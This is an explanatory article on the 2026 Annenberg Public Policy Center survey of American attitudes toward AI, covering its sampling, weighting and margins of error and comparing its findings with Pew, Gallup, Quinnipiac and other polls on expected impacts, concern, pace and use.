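# The 2026 Annenberg survey on AI: what Americans expect from it and how they want it regulated

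## How the survey was carried out

In May 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, published a national survey of American opinion on artificial intelligence (AI). Its press release, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, reports that 42% of the 1,330 adult citizens who answered expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States over the next ten years, while 17% expected a positive one. It also reports that 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The center surveyed nearly the same people again that summer and found little change in either view, but many more of them now opposed new data centers (the buildings full of computers on which AI runs) in their area.

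### Who asked, and when

The Institutions of Democracy division of the Annenberg Public Policy Center (APPC) ran the survey. The center was founded in 1993 and studies the role of communication in public understanding of politics, science and health. The political scientist Matthew Levendusky directs the division and leads a long-running study of the same name. The AI questions were part of the 37th wave of the division's national survey, which also asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled inflation or immigration better than Donald Trump.

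The Annenberg Public Policy Center (APPC) wrote the questions and hired SSRS, an independent research company, to do the interviewing. SSRS interviewed 659 people between 17 February and 1 March 2026 and another 671 between 9 and 20 March, who together make up the spring wave. The APPC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a topline document dated 7 May, gives the wording of each question and the percentage of people who chose each answer.

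The summer wave ran from 16 June to 19 July 2026, again in two halves, with 1,320 respondents. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's topline for this wave is dated 10 August and is the second titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The center also issued a press release in August, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*.

### From a list of addresses to 1,330 answers

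The APPC uses a probability panel, a standing group of respondents whom the pollster picked at random and then persuaded to join. Many online polls rely on people who sign themselves up. Probability panels cost a good deal more than volunteer ones. According to *Survey Experience and Nonresponse in an Online Probability Panel* (2025), a study of why panel members skip surveys, they also give markedly better data, partly because bots and fake respondents cannot sign themselves up.

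*Institutions of Democracy National Panel* (Su, Boote and Olzinski, 2024) describes how SSRS built this panel in 2024. The company first sorted US household addresses by region and by who probably lived there, using categories such as "likely Spanish speaking" and "likely conservative Republican". It then drew addresses at random within each category, to make sure it got enough people from groups that would otherwise be underrepresented: adults who never finished high school, Hispanic and Black adults, Spanish speakers, people aged 18 to 24, and Republicans, especially Trump supporters.

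People at the chosen addresses filled in a registration survey, and SSRS then asked them to join the panel. SSRS recruited about 19% more members than it needed so that it could choose among them. It almost automatically selected people with a high school education or less, people who had not voted in 2020, Republicans, Trump voters, the youngest adults, and Black, Hispanic and Asian members.

In May 2024 SSRS invited 2,678 of these people to the panel's first wave, and 1,620 completed it. SSRS dropped nearly all the rest, keeping only new recruits without a high school diploma. Of the 1,620, 1,541 answered on the web and 79 by telephone, and all but 14 answered in English, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Constitution Day Survey 2024* (2024), which used the same interviews to report what Americans know about the Constitution. Web members got up to six reminder emails, plus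 up to five texts if they had agreed to receive them. Telephone members got up to five calls. SSRS paid everyone who finished and offered more to people with a high school education or less. The two AI waves of 2026 were also mostly web interviews, with a small number by phone.

### What the weights do

The sample still did not match the population. In the first wave, 51.8% of respondents had a college degree, compared with 35.9% of adult citizens. Pollsters usually correct for this by weighting, which means counting some respondents as more than one person and others as less so that the sample resembles the population. After weighting, graduates made up 37.7% of the sample. On average, each graduate counted as about 0.73 of a person, and each respondent whose schooling ended with high school counted as about 1.74.

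SSRS weighted the responses in stages. Each respondent started with a weight based on their chance of selection, so that people from heavily sampled categories counted for less. SSRS then used information from the registration survey, such as internet use and civic engagement, to raise the weights of people who resembled those who had failed to register, to join or to complete the first wave. Finally, SSRS used a method called raking, in which a computer adjusts the weights to match the population on one trait at a time. Each adjustment slightly disturbs the earlier matches, so the computer repeats the cycle until all the traits match about as closely as they can together. Most of the population targets came from Census Bureau surveys.

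SSRS weighted the sample so that respondents' recalled 2020 presidential votes matched certified election results within five groups of counties, ranging from the most pro-Trump to the most pro-Biden. This adjustment matters a lot for a survey about government because the raw sample had too few Trump voters. The last two rows below are totals across the county groups that Su and colleagues report.

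| Share of adult citizens, first wave, May 2024 | Population | Raw sample | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| College graduates | 35.9% | 51.8% | 37.7% |
| High school or less | 36.4% | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Men with high school or less | 19.0% | 7.3% | 17.0% |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 12.0% | 8.8% | 11.3% |
| Recalled voting for Trump in 2020 | 34.1% | 27.7% | 33.2% |
| Recalled voting for Biden in 2020 | 37.3% | 39.5% | 38.2% |

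The weighted figures fall slightly short of their targets, probably because SSRS capped the largest weights to keep any one respondent from counting too heavily. Men with little schooling needed the largest correction in the table, with each one in the sample counted as more than two.

These numbers describe the panel's first wave, almost two years before its members answered the AI questions. The 2026 toplines don't include a similar table. They list age, sex, race, education and region as weighting traits, but the weight is named "weight_recall_4", which suggests that recalled vote is still used too.

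### The margin of error

Weighting has a price. If a few hundred people count double, then chance in who those people happen to be counts double as well, and the estimates become noisier. The design effect measures how much noisier. SSRS's 2024 formula, with *w* for each person's weight and *n* for the number of people, is

design effect = n × Σw² / (Σw)²

The design effect is exactly 1 when all respondents have equal weights. It would be 1.25 if half the sample had a weight of 0.5 and the other half a weight of 1.5. The APPC reports a design effect of 1.68 for the spring wave, so its 1,330 respondents provide about as much information as an unweighted simple random sample of 790 people.

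The margin of error follows from that:

margin = 1.96 × √(design effect × p(1 − p) / n)

Here *p* is the share giving some answer, and 1.96 is the number of standard errors that covers 95% of samples. Pollsters usually quote the margin for *p* = 0.5, where it is widest. For the spring wave, 1.68 × 0.25 / 1,330 is 0.000316. The square root of that is 0.0178, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.035, or ±3.5 percentage points. Answers further from 50% have smaller margins, so the margin for the 17% who expected a positive effect is about ±2.6 points. Sampling chance could not plausibly explain the gap between 17% and 42%.

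The margins of error are wider for smaller groups. Using the whole sample's design effect, though each group's own may differ somewhat, the margin is ±5.0 points for the 646 Democrats in the spring topline, ±5.6 for the 519 Republicans, and ±11.8 for the 115 independents. There are so few independents because the APPC counts leaners, people who call themselves independent but say they lean to a party, with that party; the August topline defines independents a little more broadly. In the spring, 53% of Republicans said that government had done too little about AI. Given the margin for Republicans, the true figure could be anywhere from about 47% to 59%, so the spring wave alone is not enough to establish whether most Republicans held that view.

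### People who never joined

The margin of error of ±3.5 percentage points covers only chance in drawing the sample. Su and colleagues warn that other errors may be larger or smaller, and there is no formula for calculating their size.

The obvious concern is people who refuse to take part. The first wave's 60% completion rate is a share of 2,678 people who had already agreed to join a panel. The 2024 methods report has no figure for the households that ignored the mailed invitation. NORC's *Response Rate Transparency in U.S. Probability Household Panels* (2024) puts the share of invited households that join a panel, with ordinary mailed invitations, at 5% to 10% at best. NORC is a research organization that sells a rival panel, and its paper is partly an advertisement, but its arithmetic is correct. In its worked example, 10% of invited households join, 60% of those complete a first profile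 survey, 30% of those stay active, and 60% of those answer a given questionnaire, which gives an overall response rate of 1.08%.

A similar survey supports this. In February 2026, starting on the same day as the APPC's spring wave, SSRS also interviewed people for the Pew Research Center, a polling organization with its own panel recruited by mail. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Methodology*, report that 87% of the panel members they sampled answered, but that the response rate is 3% when they count everyone who refused to join or later dropped out. If the APPC's letters did about as well as NORC's typical ones, its first wave would have had a response rate of 3% to 6%, and two more years of dropouts would have lowered it.

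The results can still be accurate with a rate that low, but they depend on the assumption that, among people of similar age, schooling, past vote and so on, those who join panels think about AI much as those who don't. Weighting can correct for a shortage of men without diplomas, but the absence of those who distrust anything on a screen is harder to correct for. The adjustment for internet use at the recruitment stage will have helped somewhat. A mostly online panel that misses people who never use AI would tend to understate pessimism about it, because they were the most pessimistic group in the summer wave.

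### The same people, four months later

Of the 1,330 people who answered in the spring, 1,241 (93%) answered again in the summer wave, which had 1,320 respondents in total. That is a high retention rate for a gap of three to five months, but it doesn't account for people who left the panel between 2024 and early 2026.

Surveying the same people again makes change easier to detect. When a pollster compares two separate samples, each adds its own sampling error to the difference. When the same people answer twice, much of that error cancels out, because a respondent who was unusually pessimistic in March is probably still pessimistic in July. The August topline reports change both ways. For the change in the share expecting a negative effect on the country, treating the waves as separate samples gives a margin of error of ±4.8 points, and following individuals gives ±3.7. The APPC's press release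 uses the first, more cautious method.

Repeating the survey is much less useful for checking how many Americans hold a given view. If the panel lacked some kind of person in February, it still did in July, so the two waves may agree because they share the same flaw.

The first interview may also have changed the answers in the second, an effect survey researchers call panel conditioning. Someone asked for a position on data centers in February may start to notice them in the news, and may have firmer views by June than someone who wasn't asked. The best-known concern is about members who have answered many questionnaires, as the APPC's have. If every wave since May 2024 went to the national panel, an original member could have completed eleven before the spring wave.

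Pew tested for this on its own panel. *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research* (Amaya, Hatley and Lau, 2021) describes an experiment that began in November 2019, when the whole panel took a survey on news and media. The researchers then sent 1,000 randomly chosen members no surveys on that subject for eleven months and invited the other 10,855 to take six more. In August 2020 both groups, along with a batch of new recruits, answered some of the original questions again. In the group surveyed more often, 50% said they followed government and current affairs "most of the time", compared with 57% of the other group. This is the opposite of what we would expect if repeated questions made people follow the news more. The researchers think the most likely explanation is that people exaggerate good habits less once they trust the pollster. They found no sign of harm to Pew's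 estimates beyond a slight rise in voter registration.

That is decent evidence, though it concerns habits and party ties, which most adults settled long ago. Opinions on a nearby data center are newer and may be easier to change. NORC's *Panel Conditioning* (2023) adds that researchers expect stronger effects in studies that repeat the same measures on the same people, as the APPC's two waves did.

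The standard way to find out would be to ask a fresh random sample the summer questions too and compare the answers. *Identifying Panel Conditioning with Refreshment Samples* (Okubo, 2026) proves that even this method has limits. If nobody dropped out between waves and the earlier interview shifted everyone's answers by a consistent rule, a fresh sample could reveal the interview's effect exactly. Once some people drop out for reasons connected with their opinions, several different effects can fit the same data. For questions with a fixed list of answers, like the APPC's, the comparison in Okubo's model can only test whether the earlier interview had any effect at all. The summer wave includes 79 people who were not in the spring one, but the topline does not identify them as new recruits, and a group of that size has a margin of error of about ±14 points.

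### Expectations and feelings

The margin of error also doesn't account for the effects of question wording, and Gottfried and colleagues give the same warning about Pew's own polls. Much of the wording problem with the APPC's survey arose later, when other people reworded the question as they described the results.

In its main question, the APPC asked people to predict AI's impact on the U.S. over the next 10 years. The possible answers ranged from very positive to very negative, with "equally positive and negative" in the middle. The only AI question about a feeling in either wave was in the spring, when the APPC asked how worried people were about losing their own job or working hours to AI. The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* described the public as "far more uneasy than excited" about AI, but the APPC had not asked whether people were uneasy or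 excited.

ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* makes two mistakes in its headline: 42% is not most, and the question was about the United States, not respondents' own lives. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The government hasn’t done enough to regulate AI* was closer to the data. It called Americans "skeptical" that AI would benefit society and gave the margin of error. The APPC was partly responsible for the exaggeration. In its press release, the research analyst Shawn Patterson Jr. said of Americans and AI that "what they see concerns them", and several outlets repeated the line.

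Pew asks people how they feel about AI. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 52% of adults said in late June 2026 that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, while 9% were more excited than concerned and 37% felt both equally. In the APPC's summer wave, which was in the field that same week, 39% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country. These figures do not conflict, because a person can be more concerned than excited about AI and still expect it to do equal amounts of good and harm.

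## What Americans expect AI to do to the country

In both waves, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked people whether, "over the next 10 years," "the impact of artificial intelligence (AI) on the U.S. will be" very positive, somewhat positive, equally positive and negative, somewhat negative or very negative. They could also say they were not sure.

The Pew Research Center asked almost the same thing in the same weeks. From 17 to 23 February 2026, 5,119 adults on its panel answered one question about AI's impact "on society over the next 20 years" and another about its impact "on you, personally" over the same period (Pew Research Center, 2026). They had the same six answers to choose from.

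| Answer | APPC spring: the US, 10 years | APPC summer: the US, 10 years | Pew February: society, 20 years | Pew February: you personally, 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 7% | 8% | 4% | 6% |
| Somewhat positive | 11% | 10% | 12% | 17% |
| Equally positive and negative | 32% | 35% | 31% | 27% |
| Somewhat negative | 20% | 18% | 20% | 19% |
| Very negative | 22% | 21% | 20% | 12% |
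| Not sure | 9% | 8% | 13% | 19% |
| **All positive** | 17% | 18% | 16% | 23% |
| **All negative** | 42% | 39% | 40% | 31% |

(Some totals differ by a point from the sum of their parts because of rounding.)

Headline writers tend to treat five attitudes toward AI as one: what people think it will do to the country, what they think it will do to them, how they feel about it, whether they think it is moving too fast, and whether they like it overall. A person can hold almost any combination of these.

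### More pessimists than optimists, but no majority

In the spring wave, pessimists outnumbered optimists by almost two and a half to one. The net score, the positive share minus the negative share, was −25, with a margin of error of about ±5 points. That margin is wider than the ±3.5 for a single percentage because a sample with too many pessimists will usually also have too few optimists. Even so, the net score is clearly negative. Pessimists were also more emphatic, with three people choosing "very negative" for every one who chose "very positive".

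But most Americans did not predict a negative effect. Allowing for sampling error, the true figure behind the 42% is between 38% and 45%. Another 41% chose the middle answer or were not sure, and in the summer wave that group, at 43%, outnumbered the pessimists. The fall in pessimism between the waves, from 41.9% to 39.5%, is well within the margin of error. The phrase "many Americans" in the headline of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's press release is accurate, but describing Americans as "broadly pessimistic", as one of its subheadings does, is a stretch.

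The middle answer covers people with very different expectations. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases and destroy careers would choose it. Someone who expects AI to change little might also choose it, because the APPC did not offer "little or no effect" as an answer.

Some polls offer no neutral option, and in these a majority views AI negatively. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good, according to Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026). Verasight's *AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited* (2026) reports that in June 59% disagreed that AI was having a positive impact on society, which leaves about 41% who agreed.

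Those results are closer than one would expect from the APPC's figures. If the APPC's middle and unsure groups had split like everyone else, about 71% would have been negative and 29% positive. Perhaps many people in the middle lean towards "good" when they have to choose, though the polls differ too much in wording and date to be sure.

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, the economist Max Roser (2026) compared five recent surveys and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all of them, though the size of each group depended a good deal on whether people could choose a middle answer. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that a narrow majority, 51%, told The Economist and YouGov in May that they felt pessimistic about AI's effects on society, while 25% felt optimistic.

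Pew's February survey is the best check on the APPC's figures, and its results are similar. In Pew's survey, 40% expected a negative effect and 16% a positive one, compared with 42% and 17% in the APPC's. Pew asked about the next twenty years and the APPC about the next ten, but this seems to have made little difference, I suspect because few respondents pictured 2036 or 2046 in any detail.

The Pew survey is a little less independent as a check than it looks, because SSRS did the interviewing for both it and the Annenberg survey, and both miss people who throw away letters from pollsters. Pew's larger "not sure" group may come from how openly it offered that answer. In the telephone version of the personal question, interviewers end the list of answers with "Or are you not sure?" (Pew Research Center, 2026).

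### Worse for society than for me

Pew's respondents were much less pessimistic about AI's effect on their own lives than about its effect on society, with net scores of −8 and −24 respectively. The share expecting a very negative effect was 20% for society and 12% for themselves, while the "somewhat negative" share hardly differed.

One explanation is optimism bias, most people's tendency to think that bad things are more likely to happen to somebody else. The figures on jobs seem to fit. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a telephone poll of 1,397 adults in March, in which 70% thought AI would reduce the number of job opportunities, but only 30% of those with jobs were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor at Quinnipiac, said that people seem reluctant to "picture themselves on the losing end".

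These answers are consistent, because AI could hurt the country by seriously harming a minority of people while sparing most respondents. If it eliminated one job in five, everyone who predicted fewer jobs would be right, and so would most of the people who expected to keep theirs.

A University of Wisconsin-Madison survey allows a better test because it includes a category between society and oneself. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 adults in October 2025 how risky and how beneficial AI would be for society, for the average American and for them personally. The figures below are the shares who chose one of the top two of five answers.

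| | Society | The average American | You personally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 48.6% | 34.7% | 24.1% |
| Beneficial | 25.5% | 22.7% | 25.3% |

The share of respondents who saw high risk was 14 points lower for the average American than for society, and another 11 points lower for themselves. Optimism bias could explain the 11-point drop but not the 14-point drop, which doesn't involve respondents' views of their own risk. The larger drop is probably because people think of some harms as damage to things they share. For example, an election full of faked videos damages a country without obviously affecting the average voter's daily life.

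Respondents expected AI to benefit them only slightly more than it benefits others. This is also hard to explain by simple optimism about their own prospects, which should have produced a larger gap. They seem to expect the benefits to be spread fairly evenly and the harms to fall on other people, which would also explain the milder views of AI's personal impact that Pew found.

Experience probably plays a part. People see AI's effects on their own lives directly, but learn about its effects on society mostly from the news. Users' own experiences are often positive. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 30% of adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said chatbots hurt it. Experience cannot be the whole explanation, because half of adults did not use chatbots at all.

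The order of the questions may have widened the gap. Pew's topline lists the society question before the personal one, with no instruction to randomize their order, and people who have just predicted harm to society may think the next question asks how their own situation differs.

Despite the gap, many people are also concerned about their own lives. When Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives, without offering a middle answer, 55% chose harm and 34% chose good, compared with 44% and 38% in April 2025. ScienceBlog's headline about most Americans expecting worse lives was wrong about the APPC's survey, but it would have fairly described Quinnipiac's. People who might have chosen a middle answer seem to have mostly chosen harm, unlike in the ABC poll, so it would be a mistake to treat the middle group as either secret optimists or secret pessimists.

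### Concern and excitement

Pew has the longest record of how Americans feel about AI. It asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel "more excited than concerned", more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. Its June topline gives the full series (Pew Research Center, 2026).

| Date | More concerned | Equally | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
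| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern about AI rose from 37% to 52% over five years, but the whole rise took place between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, and concern has stayed level since. Pew used different wording in 2021, asking about "artificial intelligence computer programs" after explaining what they were, but its December 2022 survey used the current wording and got nearly the same result.

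OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks before the December 2022 survey, so the jump came in the months when many Americans were first getting to know chatbots. That doesn't prove chatbots caused it. Americans have since heard more about AI without becoming more concerned overall. The share who had heard "a lot" about AI rose from 33% in summer 2023 to 47% in June 2025, while the share who were more concerned than excited went from 52% to 50%.

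The share of Americans counted as excited about AI in 2026 depended on how the pollster asked. Pew's 9% is the share whose excitement outweighs their concern. Quinnipiac asked about the two feelings separately and found 35% at least somewhat excited and 80% at least somewhat concerned, so at least 15% must have been both. In June, Verasight found that 48% agreed that they were excited about the possibilities AI brings to their lives, while 61% agreed that they felt anxious about its rise.

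### Harm and good in the present

In its annual survey with Bentley University, Gallup asks Americans about what AI does now. The question, as printed in Gallup's (2025) report on the previous year's survey, is "In your opinion, does artificial intelligence…?", and the answer options are more harm than good, equal amounts of harm and good, or more good than harm. Gallup (2026) interviewed 3,270 adults from 4 to 11 May. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39% chose more harm, 52% equal amounts and 9% more good.

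The share saying AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023. It fell to 31% in 2024, when 56% chose equal amounts and 13% more good, according to Gallup's *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and was still 31% in 2025. The eight-point rise in 2026 is too large to be sampling error, since the margin of error in 2025 was under three points and the 2026 sample was slightly bigger. But the rise only returned the share to about its 2023 level.

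Pew's series shows neither the dip nor the recovery. The two pollsters may both be right, because someone can come to think that AI does as much good as harm and still be more concerned than excited about it. Quinnipiac also asked about good and harm, in daily life, and its results moved in the same direction as Gallup's over roughly the same year. Americans seem to have judged AI's effects more harshly in 2026 than in 2025, while their feelings about it, already mostly uneasy, did not change.

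Pollsters can muddle these distinctions too. In its 2025 report, Gallup headed a page "Americans continue to see AI as doing more harm than good", then explained below that 57% thought it did equal amounts of both.

### Whether AI is moving too fast

In Pew's February survey, 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, 2% too slowly and 19% at about the right pace, while 16% were not sure. In late September the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and NORC, asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said too quickly, 8% too slowly and a quarter about the right pace.

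Between February and September, the share of Americans who said "too quickly" may have fallen substantially or not changed at all, even though the headline figures match. Pew offered a "not sure" option, which 16% chose. If they had been forced to pick a pace, the "too quickly" share could have been anywhere from 63% to 79%. AP-NORC's three answers account for about 97% of its respondents, so hardly anyone was left unsure. Among people who gave an opinion, 75% said "too quickly" in Pew's survey and about 66% in AP-NORC's.

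The wording differed as well. AP-NORC asked about AI technology in the US, which may bring foreign competitors to mind and could help explain why four times as many people answered "too slowly". A third poll, by The Economist and YouGov, found 71% saying "too fast" in May. There is no good evidence that concern rose in the spring and fell in the summer, although the three results in date order (63%, 71% and 64%) could give that impression. All three polls do support the claim that a clear majority of Americans think AI is moving too fast.

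In a March Quinnipiac poll, 51% said AI was developing faster than they had expected. That answer doesn't necessarily indicate concern, because someone pleased with the pace could also give it.

### Liking and disliking AI

General favorability is the vaguest of the five attitudes. It has no time frame, and people can dislike AI because of its effect on their children's homework or because they dislike the people who sell it. The best 2026 measurement from around the time of the spring wave is an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, taken from 27 February to 3 March. Fortune (2026) reports that 26% had a positive view of AI and 46% a negative one. Another 27% were neutral, according to Gizmodo's *People Hate AI Even More Than They Hate ICE, Poll Finds*. The word "hate" in that title overstates the result, since more than half of the voters polled were positive or neutral.

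Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that 46% of respondents viewed AI favorably and 45% unfavorably in early October, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier, though the change may be partly noise. The nearly even split is an exception to the pattern Roser found in his five surveys. Fewer than one in ten of Navigator's respondents took no side, compared with more than a quarter of NBC's, so the difference between the two polls does not show that AI became popular over the summer.

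### How the polls would count one person

Suppose Dana runs a bakery and has a chatbot do her accounts. She is more excited than concerned about AI. She thinks it does about as much harm as good, expects the same of its future effects on the country, and believes companies are developing it too fast.

| Poll | Dana's answer | Share who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| APPC, spring: effect on the US | Equally positive and negative | 32% |
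| Pew, February: effect on society | Equally positive and negative | 31% |
| Pew, February: effect on you | Probably positive | 23% |
| Pew, June: feeling | More excited than concerned | 9% |
| Quinnipiac, March: excitement | Very or somewhat excited | 35% |
| Gallup, May: harm or good | Equal amounts | 52% |
| Pew, February: pace | Too quickly | 63% |
| AP-NORC, September: pace | Too quickly | 64% |
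| NBC News, February–March: view of AI | Probably positive | 26% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October: good or bad for society | Either, since she must choose | 42% or 57% |

Pew's figures alone would put Dana in both a majority of 63% and a minority of 9%. A journalist who read the 63% as the share of people against AI would wrongly count Dana, a fan of AI, among them.

The toplines don't show how many people share Dana's exact combination of views, but Pew's February figures give a minimum for part of it. Pew asked the same people about AI's pace and its effect on society. Since 63% said AI was advancing too quickly and 40% expected a negative effect on society, at least 23% thought it was moving too fast but didn't expect a negative effect, which is more than a third of those who said "too quickly".

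## Which effects people expect, and who is most pessimistic

The APPC also asked about AI's impact on thirteen parts of American life, again over the next ten years and with the same answer choices. Medical research was the only one where more people expected good than harm.

| Area | Wave | Positive | Negative | Net score | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical research and discoveries | Spring | 57% | 16% | +41 | 10% |
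| Government effectiveness and efficiency | Spring | 24% | 31% | −7 | 17% |
| Education and skill development | Summer | 29% | 40% | −11 | 7% |
| The overall US economy | Spring | 19% | 38% | −19 | 17% |
| Movies, music and other creative arts | Spring | 22% | 43% | −21 | 10% |
| Household utility costs | Spring | 14% | 38% | −24 | 26% |
| Mental health and well-being | Spring | 17% | 48% | −31 | 14% |
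| Environmental protection and sustainability | Summer | 15% | 48% | −33 | 15% |
| Relations between the US and China | Spring | 5% | 43% | −38 | 30% |
| Accuracy of news and information online | Summer | 12% | 51% | −39 | 9% |
| Employment and jobs | Summer | 12% | 58% | −46 | 7% |
| Children's safety online | Summer | 11% | 61% | −50 | 12% |
| Personal privacy and data security | Summer | 6% | 69% | −63 | 8% |

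The figures come from the August topline of the Annenberg Public Policy Center. The center asked about seven areas in the spring and the other six in the summer, so the figures are not a single ranking. The delay probably mattered little, since people's view of AI's overall effect hardly changed between the two surveys. The choice of areas mattered more. The average net score was −14 for the spring areas and −40 for the summer ones, mostly because the summer list included more of the familiar worries about AI. A list with weather forecasting and translation in place of privacy and children's safety might well have produced more than one positive score.

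The August topline also renames some of the spring areas. Most of the changes are harmless, but one is misleading. In the spring, people rated AI's impact on "Relations between the United States and China", according to the May topline from the Annenberg Public Policy Center. The August topline and press release call this "U.S. competition with China", which makes it look as if 43% of Americans expect AI to weaken their country against its rival. But someone could expect relations to get worse because they think AI will put the United States far ahead.

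Relations with China was also the area where the most people were unsure (30%), followed by utility costs (26%). Net scores don't show this uncertainty. Among only those who answered positively or negatively, 90% were negative about relations with China, almost the same as the 92% for privacy. Many people in February may not have heard of any connection between AI and their electricity bill. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 40% were unsure about utility costs.

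### Why medical research is different

The wording is probably part of the explanation. A medical discovery is good almost by definition, so the question is close to asking whether AI will produce more of a good thing. Americans are less positive when asked about AI's impact on health care. Quinnipiac University found them divided, and *Public Opinion*, a summary by Stanford HAI, a Stanford University institute for AI research, reports that 44% expect a positive impact on medical care.

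Using AI in medical research also has few obvious victims. Researchers work out of public view, and patients can take a new drug without having to trust a chatbot or give up a job.

The APPC explained the low scores differently in its August press release, saying that the areas closest to people's own lives are the most negative. Privacy, children's safety and jobs fit that explanation, but utility costs and education don't. People pay electricity bills every month, yet utility costs scored better than relations with China. Education, which affects nearly every family with children, had one of the best scores.

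In a rough comparison that leaves out medical research, the average net score is −38 for six areas grouped here as close to home (privacy, children's safety, jobs, utility costs, mental health and education) and −26 for the rest. Without privacy, the difference shrinks from 12 points to 6.

The APPC did not ask about people's own lives in any of these questions, either. "Employment and jobs," for example, means everyone's jobs. People usually give milder answers about their own lives, as Pew found with AI's overall impact. Privacy seems to be an exception. Gottfried and colleagues report that 71% of adults thought AI would make their personal information less secure, while 3% thought it would make it more secure.

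Another way of grouping the areas fits the scores better. The six lowest-scoring areas are things that people already have, or want to protect, and fear AI will damage: privacy, children's safety, jobs, accurate news, peace with China and the environment. The three highest-scoring areas are activities that AI might help someone do better. This grouping is also a guess made after seeing the results, and a new list of areas would test it more fairly.

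### Jobs in general and one's own job

In the spring, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked people how worried they were that they could lose their job or see their hours reduced because of AI. According to its May press release, 41% of people with jobs were somewhat or very worried. The August topline reports the same result as 29%, because it is a share of all adults, including the 30% who said they were not working. Dividing 29% by the remaining 70% gives 41%.

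Among people with jobs, 41% were worried and 59% were not. The 41% listed for this question in the August topline is a different figure, the share of all adults who were *not* worried.

By the same calculation, about 48% of workers aged 30 to 49 were worried, compared with 40% of those aged 50 to 64 and 33% of those under 30. Yet in the summer, adults under 30 were the most likely to expect AI to harm employment in general (69%). Young people may be more afraid of never getting the job they want, which the APPC's question doesn't cover, than of losing the job they have.

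McClain and Park report that 71% of adults in Pew's June survey expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024. Only 5% expected more jobs, 10% expected little difference and 14% were unsure. In the APPC's summer wave, which overlapped with Pew's survey, 58% expected a negative impact on employment and jobs. The gap makes sense because the APPC's respondents could choose "equally positive and negative", as 23% did, and because someone can expect fewer but better jobs.

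In Gallup's survey, an even larger share, 79%, thought AI would reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. The share expecting job losses rose in both series while Pew's measure of general concern about AI stayed almost level.

### People who use AI are less pessimistic

In the summer wave, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 40% of those who had used it once to a few times and 29% of those who had used it many times or almost every day. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's August press release, the gap remains after accounting for party, age, gender, education, income, race and religion. The release also reports that when the center considered use together with how much people had heard about AI, only use predicted a less negative outlook.

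Levendusky, of the APPC, says in the release that the heaviest users are the most optimistic and that this "has been consistent across our surveys". But they were optimistic only in comparison with everyone else. In the summer, 29% of heavy users expected a positive effect and 29% a negative one. In the spring, more expected a negative effect (34%) than a positive one (23%).

The steady decline in pessimism from non-users to heavy users is also new. In the spring, 46% of non-users, 47% of light users and 34% of heavy users were pessimistic. Much of the difference between the waves comes from the 23% of non-users who were unsure in the spring. Excluding unsure respondents, the spring shares were about 60%, 51% and 36%, which follow the same order as in the summer.

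The gap between users and non-users varies enormously from one area to another.

| Net score by AI use | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical research and discoveries | +4 | +35 | +62 |
| Education and skill development | −35 | −19 | +13 |
| Government effectiveness and efficiency | −28 | −16 | +12 |
| The overall US economy | −36 | −24 | −6 |
| Accuracy of news and information online | −50 | −40 | −30 |
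| Children's safety online | −57 | −53 | −42 |
| Employment and jobs | −51 | −49 | −41 |
| Personal privacy and data security | −62 | −63 | −62 |

Americans overall expected AI to help only medical research, but heavy users also expected it to help education and government. Heavy users were still exactly as negative about privacy as people who never used AI, and almost as negative about jobs. Among people with jobs, heavy users were about as worried about losing them (42%) as light users (39%) and non-users (46%).

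### Does using AI change people's minds?

Using AI may reassure people, or people who already like AI may choose to use it. Something else could also make people both use AI and think well of it. A programmer whose employer pays for AI tools, for example, may have a secure job and friends who are enthusiastic about the technology.

The APPC's controls make some versions of this last explanation less likely, since age or education alone can't account for the gap. But they don't include occupation or a general liking for new gadgets, and they can't show whether using AI or being optimistic about it came first.

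The APPC could use its repeat interviews to check whether people who used AI more in the spring had become less pessimistic by the summer, and whether people who were less pessimistic in the spring had started using AI more. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how people respond to personalized chatbots over repeated sessions, recommends this kind of analysis for its own subject. The August press release reports a similar test for data centers, in which earlier AI use did not predict later opposition. It does not report one for views of AI's effect on the country. Four months may be too short to show much change.

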